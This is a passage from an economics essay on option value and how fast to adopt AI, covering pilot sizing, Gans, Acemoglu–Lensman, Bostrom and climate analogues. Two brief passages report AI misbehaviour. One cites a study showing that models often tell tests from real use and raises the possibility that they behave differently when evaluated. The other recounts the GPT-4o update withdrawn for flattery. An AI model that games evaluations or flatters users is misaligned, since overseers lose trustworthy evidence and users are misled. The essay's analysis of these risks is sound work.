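The objection applies well to oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a structure holds oil in commercial quantities. The uncertainty there is about the benefits of development. In most disputes over wild land, the uncertainty is about the value of what development would destroy, which people can learn about through research without developing the land. A proposal to build may prompt that research by arousing public interest, but the information still comes from the research. Graham-Tomasi adds that people often learn more by conserving more, which strengthens the case for waiting.

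The agency can learn from both waiting and use. Only use will show how claimants respond to the system, just as only drilling shows whether there is oil. But to judge the system's decisions, the agency needs caseworkers' decisions on similar claims, and a full handover would remove that comparison. The agency would probably learn most in a year when the system and caseworkers are both deciding claims.

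### The smallest informative pilot

Suppose the agency gives the system a share x of its cases for the first year. It can never take that share back, but the pilot reveals whether the system works. If it does, the agency hands over the rest and gains the full 60. If it doesn't, the agency loses 120x on the pilot cases and keeps its caseworkers for the others. The pilot is worth

10x + (0.75 × 60) − (0.25 × 120x) = 45 − 20x

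The value is 43 for a pilot on 10 percent of cases, 35 for a pilot on half of them, and 25 for a full handover. Each extra percentage point of cases lowers the value by 0.2, and the agency learns nothing more from it, so the best pilot is the smallest one that reveals the truth.

With no pilot, the value drops to 15. A very small pilot is therefore worth almost 30 to the agency, nearly as much as the QOV when it could learn everything by waiting. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, explain that Fisher and Hanemann defined a QOV for the smallest feasible development in this way, and that it can never be negative. In the version of their reply published in 1987, Fisher and Hanemann called the finding that QOV is positive "surprisingly robust". Freeman raised his assumption as an objection to Arrow and Fisher, but in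 the agency's case it leads to a first step barely larger than theirs.

The answer changes if a pilot is cheap to reverse. If taking back all the cases would cost R, and taking back a share x would cost Rx, the pilot is worth 45 + (10 − 0.25R)x. When R is below 40, the same threshold as before, a larger pilot is better because each extra case saves more in the first year than the expected cost of reversing it.

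### When a larger pilot reveals more

Fisher and Hanemann called the relation between development and knowledge the "information production function". In Freeman's version, the first step of development provides all the information, but a larger pilot will often reveal more than a small one. Attanasi and Montesano give the example of a forest, where felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out.

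Let s(x) be the probability that a pilot on share x exposes a flawed system. If the agency hands over the remaining cases unless it finds a flaw, the pilot is worth

15 + 10x + 30 · s(x) · (1 − x)

The first two terms are what the agency would get if it learned nothing from the pilot. The last term is the expected later loss of 30, multiplied by the chance of discovering the flaw and by the share of cases that the agency can still keep out of the system. A larger pilot raises the chance of discovery but reduces that share.

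| Chance that the pilot exposes a flaw | Best share | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Certain at any size | As small as possible | Just under 45 |
| Certain from 10 percent, zero below | 10% | 43 |
| √x (an even chance at 25 percent of cases) | 49% | 30.6 |
| x (an even chance at 50 percent of cases) | 67% | 28.3 |
| Zero unless the system handles every case | 100% | 25 |

For errors in individual decisions, sampling theory suggests that the agency is near the top of the table. If a flawed system makes a serious error in one claim out of 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 claims has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one. An agency that decides 100,000 claims a year could therefore find the flaw with a pilot on 3 percent of them, which would be worth about 43. This assumes that someone checks each decision carefully enough to recognize an error. The sample must also be random, because a pilot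 that starts with the easiest claims will reveal little about the harder ones.

### Learning in both ways at once

In Attanasi and Montesano's model, information arrives on its own with probability q, and use adds to that probability. They call the extra gain from being able to learn by use the "testing value". Suppose that handing over a share x adds 0.5x to the agency's chance of learning the truth.

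If q is 0.2, waiting is worth 21 and handing over everything is worth 25, so an agency that could not test would hand over everything. If it can test, its best first step is to hand over 63 percent of cases, which is worth 27.0. If q is 0.5, waiting is worth 30, so an agency that could not test would keep all its caseworkers. If it can test, its best first step is 33 percent, which is worth 31.7. The possibility of learning by use can therefore lead an agency to hand over either less or more at first, depending on what it would have done without testing. Attanasi and Montesano find both effects in their model of land development.

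Learning that is independent for one office may depend on use by another, since the auditors can report only because some other agency has already used a similar system. If two identical agencies each wait for the other to go first, neither learns anything and each gets 15. If one hands over all its cases, it gets 25, while the other can watch the result and get 45, so each would rather go second by a margin of 20. If the first agency instead runs an informative pilot on only 10 percent of its cases, it gets 43, which reduces the disadvantage of going first to 2. A small payment from the second agency, or from a central budget, would cover that difference.

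### Gans's model of AI adoption

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman then modelled AI adoption on the assumption that knowledge of its dangers arrives through time alone, and concluded that delay could be worthwhile. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans brought dependent learning into the debate on AI regulation by asking what happens if that knowledge comes from use.

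In the model, society chooses a share x of possible AI use in each of two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, with probability μ, also does harm d, which is larger than b. The later period counts for δ times as much as the first. If AI is harmful, the harm comes to light in the first period with probability x. No news is good news: if the harm has not appeared, the estimate of its probability falls from μ to

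μ(1 − x) / (1 − μx)

With a μ of 0.30, adopting AI for 59 percent of uses without incident would lower the estimate to about 15 percent.

If society can reverse its adoption, it stops using AI as soon as it finds harm. The total to maximize is

x(b − μd) + δ · max{0, b − μd + μx(d − b)}

The first term is the expected result of early use. The second is the result of the later period, in which society uses AI fully if it expects a benefit and otherwise not at all. Because the total never curves downwards as x rises, one of the two extremes is always best. Full adoption is worthwhile if

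μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

Let b be 1, d be 3 and δ be 0.9. Without learning, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below one third. If use reveals the harm, the limit rises to about 0.49. At a probability of 0.40, for example, full adoption has an expected loss of 0.20 in the first period. But there is a 60 percent chance of finding that AI is safe and gaining 1 in the later period, which is worth 0.54 today, so the total is 0.34. (Gans's 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator of this formula, which would put the limit at 0.90, but its objective function requires a plus.)

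If adoption is irreversible, society can never go below its first-period share. When it will expand unless it finds harm, the total is

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b) · x(1 − x)

The last term has the same form as the one in the agency's formula. Here x is the chance of finding the harm, and 1 − x is the share of uses that society can still protect from it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = ½ + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)]

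This is the best first-period share when it lies between 0 and 1 and the total is positive.

Gans compares learning by use with "lab learning", in which researchers find harms without real-world adoption. His table shows how each kind changes first-period adoption compared with no learning. An optimistic planner is one who already expects the benefits of AI to exceed its harms.

| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
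|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | Accelerate | Delay if optimistic, accelerate if pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Delay if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

With the same benefit, harm and discount factor as before, the best first-period shares are:

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab finds every harm, irreversible |
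|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 0.37 | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Learning by use accelerates adoption over a narrower range than it seems to. If adoption is reversible, an optimistic planner would adopt AI fully even without learning, so learning by use changes the decision only when the chance of harm is between 0.33 and 0.49. If adoption is irreversible, learning by use brings forward some adoption only when that chance is between 0.33 and about 0.375, and it reduces adoption when the chance is between 0.21 and 0.33.

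Gans's 2025 published article keeps the conclusion that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, and more so if society can reverse that adoption. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers from the journal Economic Policy, describes the precautionary argument as "turned on its head".

That is too strong, because the result depends heavily on the assumption that the chance of finding harm equals the share of use. If a very small pilot could reveal the truth, as Freeman assumed, a planner who put the chance of harm at 0.40 could learn it with almost no early loss. The total would be 0.54, compared with 0.34 for full adoption, even though adoption is reversible. Gans's own policy advice is closer to this pilot approach. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms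 while the damage can still be limited.

Gans also finds that preparing for harm can make learning by use less valuable. If better cybersecurity or social insurance reduces d, early mistakes do less harm, but discovering them is also less useful. In the agency's case, halving the possible loss from 120 to 60 would halve the gain from detecting a flaw, so the agency would have less need for a large pilot to look for one.

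### Testing before release

Gans's planner weighs everyone's benefits and harms, but a developer that decides how widely to release its own system bears only part of the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that can release a system to everyone at once or first try it on a limited group, which they call beta testing. A test on n people produces information with probability (n/κ)^α. Here κ is the number of people who make it certain, and α is between 0 and 1, so the first testers reveal the most. If the expected harm is too high for immediate release, the best size for the test is

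n = κ · (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

up to a maximum of κ. N is the whole population. Λ is the expected later gain per person from deciding with the test results, divided by the expected net harm to society from each tester's use now, with each period weighted by its importance.

If κ is 10 percent of the population, α is one half and Λ is 0.1, the test should include 2.5 percent of the population, which gives it an even chance of producing information. A developer that put Λ at 0.2 would include the full 10 percent. Guerreiro and colleagues expect developers to overestimate Λ because they ignore most of the harm to others and tend to be optimistic about the rest.

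A tax equal to the harm would normally correct this. But if the tax is charged after the harm occurs, optimistic developers expect to pay little. A tax set in advance would have to correct for each developer's optimism, which the regulator can't observe and developers would understate to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage rule avoids both problems. The regulator first limits the size of the test, then uses the results to approve a general release or order a withdrawal.

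Their finding that a risky system always deserves some testing follows from their assumptions that the first few testers are extremely informative and that a test has no fixed cost. They acknowledge that, with a fixed cost, it would be best neither to test nor to release some systems.

One model of irreversible release gives the later period no weight. The regulator then follows the ordinary cost-benefit rule, allowing a release only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. But this also removes any reason to learn. The agency's pilot on 10 percent of cases is irreversible for those cases and still worth 43, because the agency can use what it learns to decide about the other 90 percent.

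Regulators already use limited trials of this kind. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try new products on a limited number of customers under supervision. More than 50 regulators have followed, and the European Union's AI Act also provides for sandboxes. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their work, many people found it implausible that a company would hold back a system to learn about its risks to society. They now cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model announced in April 2026, as a case of a company doing so voluntarily.

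### Pilots that build skill

A pilot may also teach an organization how to use AI, which is useful even if the pilot reveals nothing about the system's faults. In Tewari's model, a firm can deploy an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. The firm will see how much AI has improved by the next period whichever option it chooses, so learning about the technology is independent of its choice. Learning to prepare data, check outputs and redesign the work is dependent, because a firm gains those skills only by using AI.

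A pilot is better than waiting if the skill it builds adds more to the value of the later decision than the pilot costs. In one of Tewari's illustrations, full deployment costs 2, a pilot costs 0.12, and the best available AI is likely to improve by 80 percent. If an installed system could use only a fifth of that improvement, deploying now would be worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117. The pilot would be better than waiting as long as it cost less than about 0.22. If the installed system could use four fifths of the improvement, deploying now would be the best choice, worth 0.358.

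Faster progress in AI can therefore be a reason both to start a pilot and to put off full deployment, which is why Tewari's paper is titled "Pilot Early, Commit Late". The advice depends on whether the skills staff gain in the pilot will still be useful with a later AI model. Training in the quirks of one product may be of little use once the supplier replaces it. Tewari counts only the firm's own gains and costs. A benefits agency applying Tewari's analysis would also have to count the harm to claimants, which would make a large pilot less attractive but would not reduce what staff learn from a small one.

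### Which harms a pilot can find

The amount of AI use needed to reveal a harm depends on how the harm arises. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well where the process being tested stays the same outside the laboratory, as it largely does for drugs and building materials, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to AI. For instance, a test can show that a chatbot writes good essays, but not whether students will lose the motivation to write their own.

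The agency can turn some dependent learning into independent learning by finding many errors in individual decisions before the system decides anything. It could run the system on incoming claims while caseworkers continue to make the real decisions, then investigate every disagreement. No claimant would be at risk, and the agency would lose only the year's saving and the cost of the trial. A trial that caught half of all flawed systems would be worth 30 before subtracting its cost, compared with 25 for handing decisions to the system now.

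A trial in which the system's decisions don't count cannot show how people would respond if they did. Claimants with good cases might give up when they can't reach a person, and fraudsters might find answers that the system always accepts. A live pilot can show such responses, and a small one may be enough if it includes a whole town or office, so that people there have reason to adapt.

Some AI systems can also tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real interactions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. If they do, good results before release are weaker evidence of how a model will behave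 afterwards, and the agency should assume a lower chance of detecting a flaw by testing alone.

More users don't help if nobody measures the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Wide use exposed the problem quickly, which supports Gans. But the expert testers had already given a warning, and better measurements might have revealed the problem without a wide release.

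The best argument for a large first step is that some harms appear only at scale. A pilot on 10 percent of claims will not overload the appeals tribunal. The agency can predict part of this harm by multiplying the pilot's appeals by ten. It can't easily predict what would happen if every office made the same mistake on the same day, or if other departments began to rely on the system's records. Enlarging the pilot in stages would reveal some of these problems before the agency dismissed its last caseworkers.

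Other harms take time to appear, so detecting them requires a longer pilot rather than a larger one. The colonoscopy studies could measure a change in doctors' unaided work only after the doctors had used AI for some time, and adding hospitals would not have made their skills fade sooner. Gans's model leaves out this delay, because its chance of discovering harm depends only on the share of use. He also sets aside the possibility that AI will concentrate economic and political power, since he doubts that learning from either laboratories or markets would do much to guide policy on it.

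A longer pilot is worth less because the agency goes without most of the savings from a working system until the pilot ends. If the agency needs two years to learn from a pilot on 10 percent of cases whether the system works, the pilot is worth about 37 instead of 43. The value falls to about 32 at three years and about 27 at four, which is still more than the 25 from handing over at once. If the agency would need five years, it would do better to hand over at once.

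## When waiting is also irreversible

The analysis so far assumes that an agency that waits a year can still hand over its cases on the same terms, so waiting costs it only the first year's saving. But waiting can also close off options, because the agency might lose the chance to hand over its cases for good, or have to spend money on the old arrangement in the meantime.

In pollution control, the irreversible step is often a failure to act, which Fisher and Hanemann (1986) call a "sin of omission" in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*. They describe lakes where nutrients from sewage feed heavy algae growth. Even after a town stops the sewage, the algae decline slowly because they recycle the nutrients, and the trout may never return if another fish has replaced them. The town can shut a treatment plant after building it, but may lose the trout for good if it waits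 too long to build. The prospect of learning therefore favours acting early, although the town can't recover the cost of the plant either.

### Two irreversibilities in climate policy

Climate policy has the same conflict on a much larger scale. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, distinguishes the "sunk costs" of a policy from its "sunk benefits". Sunk costs are a reason to wait, because a power company that buys equipment to cut its emissions can't get the money back if warming turns out to be mild. Sunk benefits are a reason to act now, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time and later policy can't quickly undo the damage from a delay.

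Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, points out that a dam, like climate change, involves both kinds of irreversibility, but with a dam both favor waiting. A planner who builds too soon loses both the valley and the money. With climate change the two conflict, because preserving the environment requires the investment.

Ha-Duong estimated which irreversibility is stronger. In his model, a planner first chooses between cutting carbon emissions strongly for two decades and staying close to business as usual. At that point, there is a 10 percent chance that the damage from warming is 7.8 times as high as in the milder case. In 2020 the planner learns which case is true, then sets a ceiling for carbon dioxide of either 450 or 550 parts per million. The planner can still reach the lower ceiling after two decades of delay, but at a higher cost.

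News is therefore useful after either first step, and the QOV of early action is a difference:

QOV = value of information after early action − value of information after delay

QOV can be negative in climate policy, but not for a dam, where the corresponding second term is zero. Information is worth most to a planner who is evenly balanced between the two ceilings.

These are some of Ha-Duong's results, as percentages of one year's gross world product. A negative extra cost means that early action is cheaper.

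| Case | Extra cost of early action, no learning | Extra cost with learning | QOV of early action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Economy adjusts more slowly | 1.24 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Economy adjusts faster | −0.56 | −0.26 | −0.30 |
| Discount rate of 3 percent instead of 4 | −13.3 | −3.99 | −9.35 |

In the central case, QOV is worth about $50 billion and offsets half the extra cost of early action (its opportunity cost), but delay is still cheaper. Delay was also cheaper in the other five of Ha-Duong's ten cases where QOV was positive. In the remaining four, early action was cheaper and QOV reduced its advantage. The prospect of learning narrowed the cost gap between the two choices in every case because a planner who can adjust later loses less from a mistake in either direction. It never changed the decision, which Ha-Duong attributes to giving the planner a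 choice of only two first steps.

Ha-Duong concludes that early cuts are valuable as insurance. His figures support the narrower conclusion that ignoring learning in a study exaggerates the disadvantage of whichever first step looks worse.

### Why the climate models disagree

Other economists got different answers. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes the tension as a choice between emitting too little today and investing too little in pollution control. In an earlier simulation, quoted by Ha-Duong, Kolstad found that sunk investment had the stronger effect unless warming could be catastrophic. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't determine whether expecting better information calls for larger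 or smaller cuts now. When they adapted an existing climate model to include learning, they found that it called for smaller cuts for most parameter values. Stephen Peck and Thomas Teisberg found that the best policy for the first 20 to 40 years was roughly the same however the uncertainty was resolved.

Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*, explains much of this disagreement. Let x₁ and x₂ be emissions now and later, and let C₂ be the later cost of both climate damage and emissions cuts. Webster proves that learning has no effect on the best x₁ if

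∂²C₂ / ∂x₁∂x₂ = 0

Emissions today may then add to the total cost later, but they don't change the cost of emitting one more tonne later. The planner's two decisions are therefore separate problems, and news that affects the second is irrelevant to the first. The benefits agency was in the same position when harm depended only on later use and the agency could freely cut the share of cases it had handed over.

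In simulations with a detailed MIT model of the climate and economy, Webster found that learning made no difference to current policy because the link between the periods was so weak. He argues that most models leave out potentially important links, such as the possibility that early emissions cuts might lead to inventions that make later cuts cheaper. A finding that learning hardly matters may therefore result from what the model omits.

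The irreversibility of emissions also has a limited effect, because it restricts the planner only if bad news would make them want to remove carbon dioxide from the air. In the models of Kolstad and of Ulph and Ulph, damage is never that severe, so the planner can respond to bad news by cutting emissions further. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* (2003) finds that early action gains option value as long as there is some chance of damage that severe. Even a small chance of catastrophe is therefore important.

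*Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, by Saphores and Carr, points out that Ulph and Ulph left sunk investment out of their model, so it can't explain their result. A more likely explanation is the one that applied to the agency when harm accumulated. A planner who expects news can emit somewhat more now and make up for it later if the news is bad.

The source of the uncertainty matters too. In Pindyck's basic model, the damage from each unit of pollution fluctuates, and society can't recover any of the cost of its policy. Society should then wait until the damage exceeds the ordinary threshold by a factor like the one in the model of a firm's investment.

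Saphores and Carr instead assume that the amount of pollution fluctuates and that damage grows faster than the amount. An upward swing then does more harm than an equal downward swing prevents, so greater uncertainty raises the average damage. They find no simple rule when this uncertainty is small, but conclude that society should cut emissions immediately when it is large enough.

Cutting emissions may also produce information. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* argues that even people who doubt that humans cause warming should want to reduce emissions, because the result would help show who is right. Raising emissions would also be informative, but society couldn't undo it. Ha-Duong suggests that the effect on learning would be small, at least in the early decades. Even the most extreme cuts then under discussion would have lowered the carbon dioxide concentration in 2020 by only 12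 parts per million, compared with a rise of about 120 since preindustrial times.

All these calculations assume that the planner makes the best possible decision with the information available. *Summary of global warming uncertainties and the value of information* (1994) finds little benefit in resolving the uncertainty immediately if researchers would otherwise resolve it within about 20 years. But early knowledge could be worth up to a thousand times more if it prevented politicians from choosing a bad policy while uncertain.

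### What the agency can lose by waiting

Suppose the agency's supplier may withdraw its offer during the year, or a new minister may cancel the project. Let c be the probability that waiting loses the opportunity permanently. With full learning, waiting is then worth 45(1 − c), and handing over now is worth 15 plus the first-year saving. The break-even saving is

45(1 − c) − 15 = 30 − 45c

With a saving of 10, the agency should wait only if c is below about 0.44. If it relies on the auditors' imperfect report, which made waiting worth 30, the threshold falls to about 0.17. A delay that is certain to reduce the later gain by a fraction c has the same effect as one with a probability c of eliminating it.

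Quasi-option value (QOV) falls more slowly, to 30(1 − c), because a lost opportunity is worth nothing with or without information. If c is 0.5, QOV is still 15, but the break-even is only 7.5, so the agency should hand over now.

Waiting may also require the agency to spend money on the old arrangement. If the caseworkers' records system needs replacing this year, and an immediate handover would avoid that cost of 12, waiting is worth 33 instead of 45. This is still more than 25, but the agency can now accept at most an 18 percent chance of losing the opportunity.

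If a hospital postpones a useful AI system for a year, some patients it would have saved may die. Their deaths are irreversible, but they need no separate option value, because no later decision can prevent them. Saving those patients is part of the first-year benefit of acting now. Suppose the agency's example applied to the hospital, and counting those lives raised the first-year benefit from 10 to 40. An analyst who counted only money saved would wrongly recommend waiting, but 40 is above the break-even of 30, so the hospital should start immediately.

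### Delaying advanced AI

Some people use option value to argue for delaying the most powerful AI systems. They say society can still build these systems later if it waits, but may be unable to undo a bad outcome if it builds them now. In one version, making an excellent future 2 percent more likely matters far more than reaching it ten years sooner. Critics reply that the same reasoning would have delayed the Industrial Revolution. The argument supports delay if people would use the time to learn something relevant and would lose little by waiting.

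The philosopher Nick Bostrom challenges the assumption that little is lost. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He considers only the interests of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If the alternative is never to build it, launching now increases their life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

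(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. But the comparison is only between acting now and never acting, the same restriction that made the ordinary cost-benefit rule misleading for the agency.

Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let P be the chance of catastrophe if launch happens today, and r the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. Waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but people die before they can benefit. The two effects balance, and launch is best, when P has fallen to

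(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Starting from a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Delays are longest when progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

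In this model, the planner knows in advance how fast the risk will fall, so the benefit of waiting is not QOV. A later version adds learning by having researchers test the finished system repeatedly. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed launch date. Bostrom finds that tests sometimes bring the launch forward and sometimes reduce the risk at launch.

He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study a system that is ready to deploy. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This supports a late pause over an early one, if the developers would stop and the finished system is safe to study.

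The short delays depend heavily on counting only people alive today. Suppose the aim is instead to maximize the chance that humanity has a long future, and other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. If the risk from AI starts at 50 percent and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay rises from about 7 years to 21, and the acceptable risk at launch falls from 10 percent to about 0.4 percent. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, from this perspective, very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that choosing the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors.

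The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this caveat is inadequate. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and people's actual preferences, and that most people would not accept even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a much longer life. He also argues that nobody should take such a step without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A longer delay alone would not meet this last objection, because the objection is about who makes the decision.

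Bostrom also lists ways a pause could become permanent. A short moratorium might become a ban, or each new group of decision-makers might find its own reasons to postpone again. In the agency's terms, these possibilities raise c. He thinks a pause by a leading developer carries relatively little of this risk, because it ends when a competitor catches up. A strictly enforced global ban has no such limit, though it would be harder for a reckless developer to evade.

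### Delaying AI laws

Option value can also be an argument against regulating AI now. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that a government that waits can still act later, when it better understands which problems need a new law. He notes that American regulators already have many tools, including consumer protection law and product recalls, as well as more than 500 federal rules, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

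This argument assumes that a law is hard to repeal. If repeal were easy, a government could pass the law now and drop it after good news. Rinehart doesn't defend this assumption, but it is plausible, since companies can't recover what they spend on compliance and officials may resist giving up their powers. The argument also assumes that existing law can limit the harm in the meantime. Rinehart writes that detection is more important than prevention for existential risks, but detecting a danger helps only if someone can still stop it.

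In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted that governments should pay something to keep their options open and avoid irreversible harm, but warned that precautions can also cause irreversible harm. A regulator therefore has to compare the harm a precaution might prevent with the harm it might cause.

The agency example shows how. Suppose a government bans the handover for a year, until it knows whether the system works, and let c be the chance that the ban survives good news. Without the ban, the agency hands over now and pays the reversal cost R if the system fails. Assuming that it notices the failure by the end of the year and goes back, handing over is worth 55 − 0.25R. The ban is better if

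c < (0.25R − 10) / 45

| Reversal cost | Largest acceptable chance that the ban outlasts good news |
|---|---|
| 120 | 44% |
| 80 | 22% |
| 60 | 11% |
| 40 or less | None |

People who want to delay advanced AI and people who want to delay AI laws can both accept the formula and still disagree, because the first group usually assumes that R is high and c is low, while the second assumes the opposite.

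In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MichaelA (2023) sets out conditions that apply to both camps. MichaelA observes that some effects fade without any effort to undo them. For example, politicians may turn to other concerns once campaigners stop drawing attention to an issue. Delay can also reduce an action's benefits or let the chance to act pass. Waiting is worthwhile only if the decision-maker expects to know more later or expects the action to become more beneficial. Those who want to postpone AI therefore need to say what researchers will learn or improve in the meantime, and those who want to postpone laws need to say what legislators will learn from deployment.

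A government can also make its own decision easier to reverse. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it is more flexible. An AI law that expires unless the legislature renews it would similarly reduce the chance that a restriction outlasts its purpose. But it could lapse while the danger remains, for instance if the companies it restrains lobby against renewal.

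## What the models say about the pace of AI deployment

The agency decides only about its own cases, but a government also has to consider how quickly such handovers should happen across the economy. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a planner who adopts AI sector by sector while learning whether it is dangerous, and who may be unable to reverse adoption in some sectors.

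### A disaster that may never come

The economy in the model has many sectors, and each uses either an old technology or a new one. The old technology's productivity, Q_O, grows at a rate g_O, and the new technology's productivity, Q_N, grows at a faster rate g_N. A sector produces Q_O a year with the old technology and αQ_N with the new one, where α measures how well the new technology suits that sector.

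The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster, and μ is society's estimate of the probability of this. If a disaster is coming, it occurs at a yearly rate λ, so a λ of 0.05 means an average wait of 20 years. After it occurs, each sector that uses the new technology does damage of δQ_N a year, where δ varies by sector.

When the disaster strikes, a sector can return to the old technology with probability 1 − η. Otherwise it is stuck with the new one, and the damage continues forever. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

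Each year without a disaster is good news, and Bayes' rule gives the rate at which the estimate improves:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

With a λ of 0.05, an estimate of 20 percent falls to about 13 percent after 10 quiet years, 8 percent after 20 and 3 percent after 40. It falls at the same rate no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology.

The planner is risk-neutral and discounts the future at a rate ρ, which is higher than g_N. If the damage in a sector would be at least as large as its output, the sector should use the new technology only when

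αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

The left-hand side is the extra output from using the new technology now. On the right, μλ is the current yearly chance of a disaster, and η is the chance that a sector is stuck when it comes. The bracket is the loss to a stuck sector, which is the old output it could otherwise have gone back to plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new output. Dividing by ρ − g gives the present value of an amount that grows at rate g forever.

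This is close to the agency's break-even rule, since both compare a present benefit with the expected loss that holding back would avoid.

### Forty years or sixty

In their main example, Acemoglu and Lensman use a discount rate of 4 percent and assume that productivity grows by 2 percent a year with the old technology. They try growth rates of 2.6 and 3.8 percent for the new technology, based on a 2023 forecast of what AI and other automation would add to American growth. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, η is 0.5, and the two technologies start out equally productive. They set the initial chance of disaster at 20 percent, doubling the 10 percent median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts to allow for lesser harms.

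Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. The adoption condition also gives the best share of sectors at each date, including for a lower η:

| Years from the start | 2.6% growth, η = 0.5 | 3.8% growth, η = 0.5 | 2.6% growth, η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% | 0% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% | 22% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% | 73% |
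| 40 | 78% | 30% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% | 100% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first column, no sector should adopt the new technology for about 18 years, both because the danger seems greatest at the start and because the new technology begins with no advantage over the old one, so early adopters gain very little. If it started out more than 25 percent more productive than the old one, the least harmful sectors should adopt it immediately.

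Adoption speeds up later, even though beliefs change more slowly by then. Expected damage is proportional to μ, so when the estimate of μ falls from 4 percent to 2 percent, the planner can accept sectors with roughly twice the potential damage.

The second column shows that adoption of a faster-growing technology starts after about 9 years instead of 18, because it builds up an advantage sooner. Surprisingly, from about year 22, fewer sectors should be using it than if it grew more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. More capable technology does more damage in the wrong hands, so damage grows as fast as productivity. Faster growth also moves most of the technology's value into the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of it.

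The size of this effect depends on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate. With a 4 percent discount rate and 2.6 percent growth, permanent damage has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount (1/(0.04 − 0.026)). At 3.8 percent growth, the multiple is 500. With a 5 percent discount rate, the order in the example reverses, and the faster-growing technology should reach full adoption first, after about 32 years compared with 36 for the slower-growing one.

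The effect also requires large damages. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth is a reason to adopt more. They add that if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance of large damage justifies a longer delay, even if the expected damage is small. The effect is therefore a good reason to doubt that rapid progress always weakens the case for waiting, but it doesn't establish that rapid progress justifies delay.

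### What reversibility buys

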